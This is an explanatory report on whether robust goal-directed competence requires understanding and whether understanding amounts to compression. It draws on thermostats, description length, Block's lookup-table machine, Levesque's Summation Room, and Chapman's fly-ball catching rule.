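# Whether goal-directed behaviour needs understanding, and whether understanding is a form of compression

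## What the question asks

Goal-directed behaviour steers the surroundings towards a particular state, and a household thermostat is one of the simplest devices that shows it. The thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. It responds only to the temperature at its sensor, and hardly anyone would say it understands heat. The computer scientist McCarthy (1979) held in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, but believing that the room is cold is much less than understanding why rooms get cold.

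Philosophers, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether any system able to reach many different goals must represent how its surroundings work. Some hold that it must, while others think that enough well-tuned responses will do. They also disagree about whether understanding the world in this way is essentially having a compressed description of it, and whether learning systems such as large language models (programs that learn to predict text) acquire such understanding as they get larger.

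### The thermostat and the caretaker

A caretaker who runs the heating of an office block can predict what will happen if someone leaves a third-floor window open overnight. The room will lose heat faster and the furnace will run longer. If the thermostat's sensor is near that window, the rooms on the far side of the building will overheat, because the furnace will keep running to warm one cold corner.

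The thermostat also compensates for the open window, in a way, because the furnace comes on more often and the temperature at the sensor stays near the setting. The difference between the caretaker and the thermostat shows when the job changes. If the thermostat were wired to a cooling unit instead of the furnace, it would switch the cooling on whenever the room was cold and leave it on as the room got colder. It also has no means of receiving a request for the cheapest way to have the top floor warm by eight in the morning, whereas the caretaker can work out a plan.

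*Competence* is reliable success at a task under the usual conditions. Both the thermostat and the caretaker have it. *Robust competence* is success that carries over to new goals or changed conditions. It comes in degrees, since the thermostat handles a cold snap as well as a mild day but fails if its switch's effect on the temperature is reversed.

The thermostat needs only a temperature reading because that reading is a *task-relevant quantity*, a number or signal that is enough to choose the right action for a given task, whatever else is true of the surroundings. The right action is the same whether the room is cold because of wind or a broken pane. The thermostat's *policy*, the rule by which an agent turns its observations and goal into an action, can be written in one line.

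*Understanding* a domain means having an internal model of how its parts depend on one another. The caretaker has such a model of the windows, sensor, furnace and rooms. A useful test of understanding is whether the person can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, traces this test to the philosopher James Woodward.

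*World model* is a more exact term. It means information that predicts what each action will lead to in each state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the surroundings will be in state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The paper allows approximate models if the error in each probability stays within a bound, and it excludes representations of only the present state. A wall of thermometers showing the temperature of every room is therefore not a world model, though it would become part of one if it came with predictions of how opening a window or turning a dial would change those temperatures.

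People can also succeed with a model that is wrong, so their success is weak evidence of what model they have in mind. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents about their heating and found two folk theories of the thermostat. In the feedback theory, the thermostat switches a constant-speed furnace on and off, which heating engineers consider simplified but essentially correct. In the valve theory, the dial works like a car's gas pedal, so a higher setting makes the heat come faster. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held the valve theory. One of them, whom he calls Bill, said he might turn the dial far up to warm a cold house quickly, which does not help with a single-speed furnace. But Bill also looked for a setting at which the heat coming in would equal the heat leaking out, and a person can keep a house comfortable that way.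 Kempton concluded that the valve theory may work well in daily use, though he called for more data.

Robust competence does not always rest on a model either. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives the example of Achilles, whose success carries over from one fight to the next mostly because of his strength, speed and reflexes. Robust competence and understanding therefore need separate definitions. If they meant the same thing, nobody could ask whether one requires the other.

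### Model-based and ability-based accounts

Much of the disagreement about whether machines understand is about what "understand" means. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula leaves out the air friction that affected the measured objects. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree about every test result but disagree about which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP, while Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because it captures how distance depends on time.

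Dr Decode holds a *model-based* account, on which understanding consists in a system's representations, algorithms or other internal properties. Dr Benchmark holds an *ability-based* account, on which understanding consists in what a system can do. Queloz and Beckmann cite two serious defenders of the ability-based view, Robert Brandom, for whom understanding is practical mastery, and Philipp Koralus, for whom competence is the part of understanding worth caring about. An ability-based account need not favour LOOK-UP. When given a time that is missing from the table, EQUATION answers and LOOK-UP fails, so anyone who counts performance on new cases as the relevant ability can accept Dr Decode's verdict while rejecting his reasons.

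On an ability-based account, the question of whether robust competence needs understanding is nearly trivial. If understanding a building's heating is the ability to manage it well across new goals and changed conditions, then any system that can do this understands the heating by definition. We can still ask whether skill at running the heating brings skill at answering questions about it. But that question is about which abilities go together, and discoveries about the system's internal workings could provide only indirect evidence.

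On a model-based account, the question is whether every system that manages the building across such changes contains a model of how the building's parts depend on one another. That is a factual question, which is why the definition of understanding given above is model-based.

The choice has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has settled which internal properties count, and that the methods for detecting them work only under limited conditions. They also describe a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law, so a model that makes no difference to behaviour should not count as understanding. Some reference to ability therefore still seems unavoidable.

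Philosophers disagree about whether understanding also requires consciousness. Chen and colleagues treat conscious experience as an extra condition that could be added to either account, and they note that there is no widely accepted theory of it and no accepted way to measure it. It also does not readily explain the difference between LOOK-UP and EQUATION. This report leaves consciousness aside because we could not check for it in a thermostat or a language model, and the factual question about internal models does not depend on it. Someone who thinks experience is essential can read "understanding" as the part of understanding that an unconscious system could have.

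### Description length

*Compression* is describing data in fewer bits by using regularities in them, where a bit is one binary digit. The standard way to make this exact is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, presents its simplest version, the two-part code. To describe data D, first state a model M, then state the data with the model's help. The *description length* is

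L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model and L(D|M) is the number needed to state the data once the model is given. M compresses D if the sum is smaller than L(D), the cost of writing the data out with no model.

For a model that gives probabilities, the second term follows from a simple formula. An event to which the model gives probability P takes −log₂ P bits to encode, so an event with probability 1/2 takes one bit, an event with probability 1/8 takes three, and a certain event takes none. Short codewords are scarce, since there are only two one-bit strings and four two-bit strings. Likely events are scarce in the same way, since at most two outcomes can have a probability of 1/2 or more and at most four can have a probability of 1/4 or more. The code with the shortest average length gives the shortest strings to the most likely events, so the better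 the model predicts events, the fewer bits are needed to describe them.

Suppose a furnace log has one symbol for each of 1,024 hours, 1 if the furnace ran and 0 if it stayed off. Written out plainly it takes 1,024 bits. In steady weather the furnace runs every fourth hour, so the log goes 000100010001 and so on, with eight exceptions scattered through it. Let M be the rule "a 1 every fourth hour" together with a reliability figure, that the rule is right with probability 127/128. Say that 60 bits suffice to write both in some agreed notation. Then:

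- each of the 1,016 hours that fit the rule costs −log₂(127/128), or about 0.0113 bits, which comes to 11.5 bits in all;
- each of the eight exceptions costs −log₂(1/128) = 7 bits, which comes to 56.

So L(D|M) is about 67.5 bits and the total is 127.5, roughly an eighth of the plain log. If the same model is used for 1,024 tosses of a fair coin, about half the symbols will be exceptions at 7 bits each, and the total will be near 3,650 bits, far more than the 1,024 needed without a model. A model that lists all 1,024 symbols at best matches the length of the plain log, since it reduces L(D|M) to zero by moving all the bits into L(M). LOOK-UP likewise saves nothing, but EQUATION does. Grünwald uses a table of falling objects as one of his examples, and one can shorten it substantially by stating the coefficients of the formula and then only the deviations from it.

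A saving like this is unlikely to be luck if the code was fixed before the data were seen. Grünwald shows that, for any such code, the chance of compressing a run of coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The weakness is in L(M), because the figure of 60 bits depends on the agreed notation. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a short description in one code and a very long one in another, so the crude two-part method risks becoming arbitrary. Later versions of the principle leave less freedom in choosing the code.

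L(M) is awkward to define for a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use another code that avoids stating the weights. Sender and receiver share the untrained network, the training procedure and the inputs. The sender transmits the correct labels in batches, and the receiver repeats the training as they arrive. Each label takes −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability given to it by the network trained on the earlier batches. A network that learns quickly soon needs few bits per label. The model's complexity is measured by how many more bits this takes than coding the same labels with the fully trained network. On two standard collections of labelled images, this measure tracked the network's error in *generalisation*, that is, correct performance on cases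 that were not in the training data, with correlations above 0.9. Two image collections are a narrow base, and the researchers say it is still an open question which notion of compression, if any, explains generalisation in large networks.

### Three claims

With these terms in place, one can pull apart three claims that discussions of the subject often run together.

1. *Necessity.* Competent action requires understanding.
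2. *Compression.* Understanding is compression, or produces it.
3. *Scale.* Understanding appears as learning systems grow in scale, meaning the size of a model, its training data and its training computation.

If thermostats count as goal-directed, bare competence at reaching a goal does not need understanding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such cases "competence without comprehension". The claim still in dispute is that robust competence needs understanding. Richens and colleagues defend a form of it, arguing that an agent that can reach a sufficiently wide range of goals, including goals with several steps, must have learned a world model. They contrast this with the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations of it.

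The claims about necessity, compression and scale are compatible because they have different subjects. Necessity concerns every possible system that does a certain job, compression concerns what understanding is or brings with it, and scale concerns what happens when people train one family of systems on more and more data. Suppose that nobody could run the office block through every change of season and tenant without a model like the caretaker's. That wouldn't settle how many bits the model takes or how a system acquires it. If the model were also very short, and a network acquired it only at a large size, all three claims would be true.

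The claims can also fail separately. If an enormous lookup table could run the building, goal-directed behaviour would not need understanding, but a network too small to hold the table might still learn the short rule. Compression and scale are also somewhat in tension, because a larger network has more room for a table.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A philosophical argument can show that one thing is possible without another, such as success without an internal model, but not how often this happens in systems that people have built. A single well-described controller that reaches its goal without a model is enough to refute the claim that every goal requires one, though harder tasks might still require one. Theorems are more general because they cover every system that meets their assumptions, whatever it is made of, but they cover no others. Richens and colleagues, for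 instance, assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. They prove that one can work out a world model from the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses one when it acts.

Experiments on trained systems examine what learning actually produces. Researchers can study reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from reward, to see which features of its surroundings an agent comes to represent when only some of them affect the reward. When researchers write the rules of a small artificial world themselves, they can check a network's internal model against the truth, but that world is much simpler than the real one. Comparing language models of different sizes can reveal a trend, but size, data and computation often increase together, so the trend alone is not enough to identify its cause.

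Tests in unfamiliar situations measure robust competence directly. On a model-based account, understanding can only be inferred from their results, as Chen and colleagues stress for test scores in general, because a high score might come from a model or from a bigger table. Mistakes can help distinguish the two. Queloz and Beckmann argue that an agent with understanding makes patterned mistakes that follow the limits of its model, while an agent without it makes erratic ones. When EQUATION is wrong about objects dropped in air, for example, it always overestimates the distance.

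## Philosophical arguments about lookup tables and compression

### Block's conversation machine

The imaginary program LOOK-UP fails when given a time missing from its table. A complete table would be a harder case, because no wrong answer would reveal that the program was only looking up its answers. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that holds conversations using such a table.

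Block was attacking a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first fixed two problems with the definition. Human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a two-hundred-line program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and returning a stock question, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Intelligent people may also fail the test because they are paralysed or are pretending to be stupid. Block therefore dropped the judge and defined intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence.

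English has finitely many words, so a person could type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagined a large team checking them all and keeping every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores these strings on tape. When someone types sentence A, it finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is over.

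The machine meets the repaired definition, but Block thought it clearly "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compared the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns Jones's method stops thinking he is a genius, though his moves are as good as before.

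Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. He claimed only that at least one kind of processing, looking up ready-made replies, does not count as intelligent. If Martians learned our languages, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, Block would count them as intelligent even if psychologists found that their minds worked very differently from ours.

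Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant something like the possession of thought or reason, but his example also applies to understanding. The machine can cope with any request, change of topic or what-if question that fits into the hour, so it is robustly competent at conversation within that limit. Yet it has no model of what people discuss with it. One objection is that the programmers needed understanding to choose the strings, but Block noted that it is logically possible for the strings to come into existence without any programmers.

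*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, which would make its internal processes irrelevant. One difference from human behaviour is that the machine cannot reply after its hour is up. Block had already answered that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years, and that the programmers could in principle store enough strings for a human lifetime.

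### Searle's Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle had published a similar-looking thought experiment in 1980. In his Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese receives messages in Chinese, follows the instructions in a large book, and hands back characters that people outside take for a native speaker's replies. The man understands none of it, so Searle concluded that the right behaviour does not show understanding. In what is called the systems reply, critics said that the man is only carrying out a program, and that the man and the book together understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. Searle wanted to show that running a program is never enough for understanding, however the program works. Block objected to only one kind of program, and he expected anyone who built an intelligent machine to give it ways of learning and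 solving problems. Block's argument is more useful here, because Searle's would apply equally to a program with an excellent internal model.

### The argument from size

Block roughly estimated how much his machine would have to store. He took a figure of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences for an hour's talk. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

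The computer scientist Hector Levesque thinks numbers like this undermine the whole style of argument. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), he replaced conversation with a task simple enough to analyse completely. In his Summation Room, a person who cannot add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum. The room contains Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then to the section given by the second, and after the twentieth finds the sum printed on the page.

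Levesque agrees with Searle that this person is not adding. But Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque puts at 10¹⁰⁰, though the usual estimate is closer to 10⁸⁰. A book with 10²⁰ of the entries would be at the limit of what anyone could build, and it would have only a one in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

Book B does the same job and is no bigger than a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums. The person uses the table to work down the rightmost column of digits, keeping a running total, then writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest to the next column. The sum is complete after ten columns and 600 table lookups. Levesque claims that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

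For Levesque, the procedure for the longer list counts as adding because it breaks the problem into parts and could easily be extended to lists of any length, unlike Book A, which has a fixed number of pages. The size of the table does not matter. One could add with a table of 10,000 sums for pairs of digits, or in binary with a table of four. Levesque even allows a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and he says that a person who uses it to work through the list of twenty is adding in an unusual way. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the same device would give the answer in one step, and he would say that its user was not adding.

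In 2007 another computer scientist, Stuart Shieber, put a physical limit on machines that work by memorising. Levesque reports that Shieber estimated, on very weak assumptions, the most bits that anything physical could store, and that every estimate was well below what Book A would need.

Block had two main answers to arguments from size. First, he was attacking a definition, so he needed only a logically possible machine. Second, anyone who amends the definition to exclude machines with explosively large stores has put a condition on internal processing, which concedes his point. Both answers seem right, but Levesque could still be right about every system that could actually exist. Robust competence might require understanding in practice, even though it does not require it by definition.

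Levesque goes further and concludes that no book could enable a person to converse freely in Chinese without also teaching that person Chinese. He reasons that if a table for adding twenty numbers would be too large, a table for unrestricted conversation would be too. This rules out a table but not other methods. Levesque can argue that any general procedure for taking numbers apart and assembling their sum deserves to be called adding, but he has no comparable argument for conversation, where a large collection of partial rules might do fairly well. Block suggested such a hybrid, which would combine a modest number of stored strings with a set of tricks like Weizenbaum's. He pointed out that it would only have to match ordinary people, who misread sentences, get bored and ramble.

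### From size to compression

The argument from size shows that a system that answers correctly over more cases than it could list must be using regularities in the right answers. Each entry in Book A takes about 40 bits, so the whole table takes about 4 × 10²⁰¹ bits. Suppose that a computer with a terabyte of storage, or 8 × 10¹² bits, always returns the right sum. The computer is then in effect a compressed description of the table, shorter by a factor of more than 10¹⁸⁸, and such a description can exist only because the sums have regularities. The conclusion is weaker for tasks in which a few cases recur often, because a system could store those cases and do badly on the rest.

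This does not show that compression is understanding. If someone asks the person with Book B whether shuffling the list would change the sum, the only way to find out from the book is to try every order, and there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. A person who understands addition can answer at once. Book B is an enormous compression of Book A, and it captures how each digit of the sum depends on the digits above it, but understanding addition involves more than that.

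Block also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses the result to control a robot that behaves exactly as you would. It solves the same equations over and over, so it needs no gigantic table, and if it can run for an hour it may be able to run for a decade. Block thinks this computer is not intelligent, though he admits the claim needs more discussion. When you do philosophy, it only calculates trajectories in order to mimic you. It clearly has a model of your body, but it is much less clear whether it has a model of anything you are talking about.

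### Whether understanding is compression

Some writers identify understanding with compression. Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician who helped found the study of description length, wrote in 2006 that "comprehension is compression". The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld stated the claim more carefully in 2018. According to Queloz and Beckmann, he holds that a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that she has a representation, and a process for using it, that generate useful information about the phenomenon at a smaller description length.

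The history of astronomy shows why the claim that understanding is compression is attractive. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades, and Johannes Kepler derived three laws from his records. Astronomers can calculate a planet's path from Kepler's laws and a few numbers that describe its orbit, such as its size and how far it departs from a circle. Newton's laws also cover moons, comets and tides. At each step, astronomers understood more and could describe their observations more briefly.

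Queloz and Beckmann accept that understanding and compression go together but deny that they are the same. On their view, understanding a domain means having a mental model that preserves its structure. Someone with such a model doesn't need to store separately what it lets them predict. Compression is thus a by-product of understanding, or, in their phrase, its "representational shadow".

The distinction is substantive. Suppose a physicist has only two measurements of falling objects. The formula d = ½gt² may well take more bits to state than the measurements themselves. If so, it compresses nothing. The physicist still understands how distance depends on time, and the formula would begin to save bits if she collected more measurements. Wilkenfeld's version seems to survive this example because it concerns the information a person can generate about the phenomenon, not just the data she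 has already collected. But that brings it close to Queloz and Beckmann's view, since she has a model before the formula saves any bits.

Queloz and Beckmann also hypothesize that we have a concept of understanding because it helps us pick out people with robust competence. We need to know which doctor to trust and which teacher to learn from, but a record of past successes takes effort to collect and usually covers only routine conditions. It is quicker to ask someone to explain a principle, or to say what would happen if something were different.

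From this they derive four pressures on human understanding:

- *Predictivity*: a useful model must predict well.
- *Storability-cum-manipulability*: people must be able to remember the model and work with it in their heads.
- *Demonstrability*: an expert must be able to display the model quickly in order to earn trust, as a doctor does when explaining a diagnosis.
- *Transmissibility*: a teacher must be able to pass the model on through speech and writing.

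Limited memory alone would still allow fairly untidy models. Queloz and Beckmann think that the need to demonstrate and to teach explains why people prize a few general principles. They express the balance as a search for the model M that minimises

L(D|M) + λL(M),

where D stands for future data and λ is the weight given to simplicity. Since nobody has the future data, people have to make do with past data, and with λ = 1 this becomes the minimum description length principle. A larger λ favours short models that leave more to be stated case by case. A smaller λ tolerates a sprawling model if it predicts a little better.

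A system under pressure only to predict should therefore arrive at what they call *opaque understanding*, which predicts well but is too complex for anyone to communicate. Their examples are large climate models and today's neural networks. An opaque model can still compress. For example, a model of 10¹⁰ bits might allow 10¹² bits of weather records to be encoded in 2 × 10¹¹ bits. The model and the encoded records together would take up about a fifth of the original space, even though nobody could read or teach the model.

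The social part of this account is plausible, but it rests mainly on an argument about what a concept of understanding would be useful for. One could test it by checking whether people form simpler models of a subject when they expect to teach it.

### Compression without understanding, and the reverse

A program that turns a novel into a .zip file compresses the novel without understanding the plot. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the program is still sensitive to some structure, because it uses repeated strings and the fact that some symbols are more common than others. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues have used an ordinary file compressor as a crude predictor to generate new data, though the results were noisy. Someone who identifies understanding with compression can similarly reply that the program understands a little about patterns of letters but nothing about the plot.

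The stenographer who rewrites Brahe's tables in shorthand is a harder case. The shorthand version is much shorter, but the stenographer has learned nothing about planets. Kepler compressed the same records using the structure of planetary motion, while the stenographer used the structure of the notation. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is "promiscuous", meaning that people can compress the same data using very different structures.

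A compressionist can distinguish shorthand from Kepler's laws by how much each shortens a record of planetary observations. If shorthand halves the length of every entry, next year's entries will need as many bits each as this year's. Kepler's laws take a fixed number of bits to state, and after that each new observation needs only enough bits to record its deviation from the prediction. With enough observations, Kepler's description will be far shorter. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, relies on a similar idea when he claims that predicting the next word well means understanding the reality behind the text.

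This is a good reply, but it changes the claim. If the best compression of a long record has to use the structure of the thing recorded, then very good compression is evidence of understanding rather than understanding itself. To say that Kepler understands planets while the stenographer understands notation, we still have to ask what each model represents, and we can't determine that from the number of bits.

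In 1993 the philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a case in which more compression seems to bring less understanding. The Sheffer stroke, written A ↑ B, means "not both A and B". Logicians can define "not", "and", "or", "if" and "if and only if" with this one symbol, and in 1917 Jean Nicod showed that a single axiom written with it, plus a rule of inference, is enough for the whole logic of these words. For ordinary reasoning, Nicod's axiom is far harder to understand than the usual longer list of axioms. Queloz and Beckmann argue that the gain in compression is illusory, because a shorter model, L(M), comes with a longer description of the data given the model, L(D|M). "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and their version of "A if and only if B" has twelve letters and eleven strokes. They add that for someone studying logic itself, the discovery that one symbol is enough was a real advance.

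Description length explains the opacity of Nicod's axiom less well than people's need for models they can work with and explain. Someone who uses the Sheffer stroke could define "or" once, as an abbreviation, and write "A or B" from then on. A handful of such definitions takes a fixed number of bits, so over many pages of reasoning the stroke system would be almost the same length as one with the usual connectives, yet people would still find the axiom opaque.

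The opposite worry is that some understanding involves no compression. Aristotle thought that a person with practical wisdom judges particular cases well without applying explicit rules, and a chess grandmaster may sense that a position is strong without being able to say why. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a model can be tacit, consisting of a settled pattern in what someone notices and infers. They add that a wise person does not store every detail of every past situation, and they take the way practical wisdom carries over to new cases as evidence of compression.

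The argument from size supports them on that point, but it does not show that the wise person has a model. Their own example of Achilles shows that success can carry over to new cases without depending mainly on a model. They also count a sense of what a situation calls for as a kind of prediction. If prediction is defined that broadly, it is hard to think of a skill that would count against their view.

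### Whether a world model is enough

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue that a system could have a world model and still lack human-level understanding. They define a world model as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules for how those states change, which is close to this report's definition. They present three cases from philosophical writing and acknowledge that each reflects one of several views of understanding.

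Gupta and Pruthi's first case is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer, built from dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To find out whether 641 is prime, one lines up 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first. Chains of dominoes then test for divisors. If they find one, a signal runs down the "divisor stretch", and otherwise down the "prime stretch". If asked why a certain domino in the divisor stretch never falls, a system that tracks every domino can answer that none of its neighbours fell, and can repeat this kind of answer back along the chain. Gupta and Pruthi say that the real explanation is that 641 is prime, and that nobody could find this out just by tracking dominoes.

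A world model could include abstract facts such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi object that if people may add any abstraction they like, no failure will count against world models, and whoever defines the states will have put the understanding in by hand. A reviewer for AAAI-26, the conference that accepted the paper, found this argument circular, because world models fall short only on the paper's narrow reading of them. Gupta and Pruthi answered that they had fixed the level of abstraction to match earlier work.

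A compressionist can use description length as a reason to accept some abstractions and reject others. Predicting the result domino by domino requires a diagram of the entire network. The rule that the signal runs down the prime stretch when the number is prime gives the result for every input in one line, and it would work just as well for a machine made of gears. An abstraction invented afterwards to rescue a theory will usually add more bits to the description than it removes.

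Mathematical proofs are harder to reconcile with the view that understanding is compression. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi discuss Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (for example, 13 = 9 + 4). The proof starts with all triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) that satisfy x² + 4yz = p. For p = 13, these are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The proof then continues as follows:

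1. Zagier gives a rule that pairs the triples off and leaves exactly one over, so the number of triples is odd.
2. Swapping y and z also pairs triples off. Because their number is odd, the swap must leave at least one triple unchanged.
3. In an unchanged triple y equals z, so p = x² + (2y)². For 13 the triple is (3, 1, 1).

Many mathematicians can easily verify this proof but struggle to understand it. A compressionist can say that understanding it means knowing its main idea, which is to count one set in two ways, and being able to rebuild much of the detail from there. But that does not explain why anyone would think of those particular triples. The proof is also already very short, and as with Nicod's axiom, its brevity seems to make it harder to understand. The compressionist's best option is probably to count bits over a large body of mathematics, where an idea used in many proofs saves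 more bits than a trick used in one.

The remaining case, Karl Popper's, concerns Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom. In this model, electrons can occupy only certain orbits, and an atom emits light when an electron jumps to an orbit further in. Bohr wanted to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies. Popper held that a person who can picture the jumps but does not know what Bohr was trying to explain has not understood the theory as the solution to a problem.

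A compressionist would count the observed frequencies as part of the data. Ten energy levels allow 45 downward jumps, so ten numbers can account for as many as 45 frequencies, and someone who sees this knows what the theory is good for. Knowing which older theories had failed is a further achievement, but it seems to be more about understanding how physicists came to the theory than about understanding atoms.

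These cases all concern whether a world model is sufficient for understanding. As the reviewer also pointed out to Gupta and Pruthi, none of them describes someone who understands a thing without a world model of it, so they do not count against the claim that understanding requires one.

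## Observation of simple systems that follow one quantity

A thermostat has only two possible actions. A fielder running to catch a fly ball and a bacterium swimming towards food have harder tasks, but each can succeed by responding to a single changing quantity.

### Catching a fly ball

A fielder has a few seconds to reach the place where a high ball will land. The fielder could calculate the ball's path from its speed, launch angle and spin, and from the wind. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out an easier method, which uses only the ball's angle above the horizon.

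Ignore air drag for now, and measure heights from the fielder's eyes. Suppose the ball starts at eye height with horizontal speed v and returns to that height after T seconds. With g as the acceleration due to gravity, its height at time t is

y = ½gt(T − t).

If the fielder is standing at the landing point, the horizontal distance to the ball is v(T − t). The tangent of the elevation angle is the height divided by this distance:

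tan(elevation) = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt/(2v).

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate, g/(2v). Take a ball with a horizontal speed of 20 metres per second that stays up for four seconds and lands 80 metres away. Three fielders who stand still see the following:

| Time | Height of ball | Tangent seen from 80 m | Tangent seen from 90 m | Tangent seen from 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 14.7 m | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.294 |
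| 2 s | 19.6 m | 0.490 | 0.392 | 0.653 |
| 3 s | 14.7 m | 0.735 | 0.490 | 1.470 |

For a fielder standing at the landing point, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle grows by 0.245 every second. At 90 metres the increases get smaller, which means the ball will drop in front of the fielder. At 70 metres they get larger, which means it will go overhead.

Now suppose that a fielder runs so as to keep the tangent rising at some constant rate c. The horizontal distance to the ball is the height divided by the tangent, or

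½gt(T − t) / ct = g(T − t)/(2c).

This reaches zero at time T, whatever the value of c, so the fielder and the ball arrive together. If the fielder at 90 metres immediately jogs forward at a steady 2.5 metres per second, the rate stays at about 0.218 and the fielder covers the missing 10 metres in four seconds. The fielder does not need to know g, v, T or the landing point, only whether the tangent is speeding up or slowing down.

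The method also works when air drag bends the ball's path. If the ball comes down to eye height while the elevation angle is still well above zero, the horizontal distance between the fielder and the ball must have shrunk to zero. Drag changes only how fast the fielder has to run. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer recommends the simpler rule of running so that the angle itself stays constant, which works for the same reason. That rule suits a ball that is already falling, since a constant angle requires the distance to grow and shrink with the height. For a ball hit to one side, Chapman added a second rule, to keep the ball's compass bearing constant.

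The argument from size implies that anyone who can catch balls of many different speeds from many starting positions must be using a regularity. This regularity is a fact about triangles, and a fielder could use it without any model of how balls fly, so a short rule for acting is not necessarily a short description of the thing acted on.

### When prediction does better

The geometry shows that a fielder could catch the ball without a model, but not that people do. Some psychologists think people predict the ball's flight, and they cite experiments in which people anticipated where a thrown tennis ball would bounce. Others think people follow rules like Chapman's.

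In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016), Belousov, Neumann and colleagues argued that one calculation could produce both kinds of behaviour. They simulated a fielder that has an approximate model of ball flight and sees the ball imperfectly, least well at the edge of its vision. The fielder estimates where everything is and how uncertain that estimate is. It then plans its run and the turns of its gaze to minimise the combined total of its final distance from the ball, its uncertainty and the energy it uses. It carries out the first step of the plan, looks again and replans. The researchers based its running speeds on Usain Bolt's sprints and on records for running backwards.

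The researchers did not program in any catching rule. They recreated an experiment in which a ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and a person started about six metres from where it would land. As seen by the simulated fielder, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rose at a nearly constant rate, and the bearing stayed constant to within five degrees. The simulated fielder followed Chapman's two rules, and two later variants, about as precisely as people had. This held when the researchers doubled all the distances.

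This result makes ordinary catches poor evidence of how fielders decide where to run. A fielder who keeps the tangent rising steadily could be following the rule or planning with a model, since both would produce much the same path.

The difference shows when the task gets harder, and the simulations point to three conditions that matter:

- *Running speed.* If the ball is going overhead and the fielder cannot get there by running backwards or sideways, the best plan is to turn away from the ball, sprint, and look round again near the landing point. The tangent no longer rises steadily, and for part of the run there is no angle to follow. The best outfielders do run with their backs to the ball, as the physicist Peter Brancazio observed in 1985.
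- *Delay.* An outfielder with about three seconds to act can ignore a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. A baseball catcher, who has only a fraction of a second, may have to move on a prediction.
- *Noise.* If the ball's flight is hard to predict, a forecast several seconds ahead is little better than a guess, and it pays to keep looking.

Belousov and colleagues varied both the delay and the noise for a ball that the fielder could not catch by watching it the whole way. When delays were long and predictions were reliable, the fielder ran straight to the predicted spot. When predictions were less reliable, it kept turning back to look at the ball. It missed the ball when delay and noise were both large.

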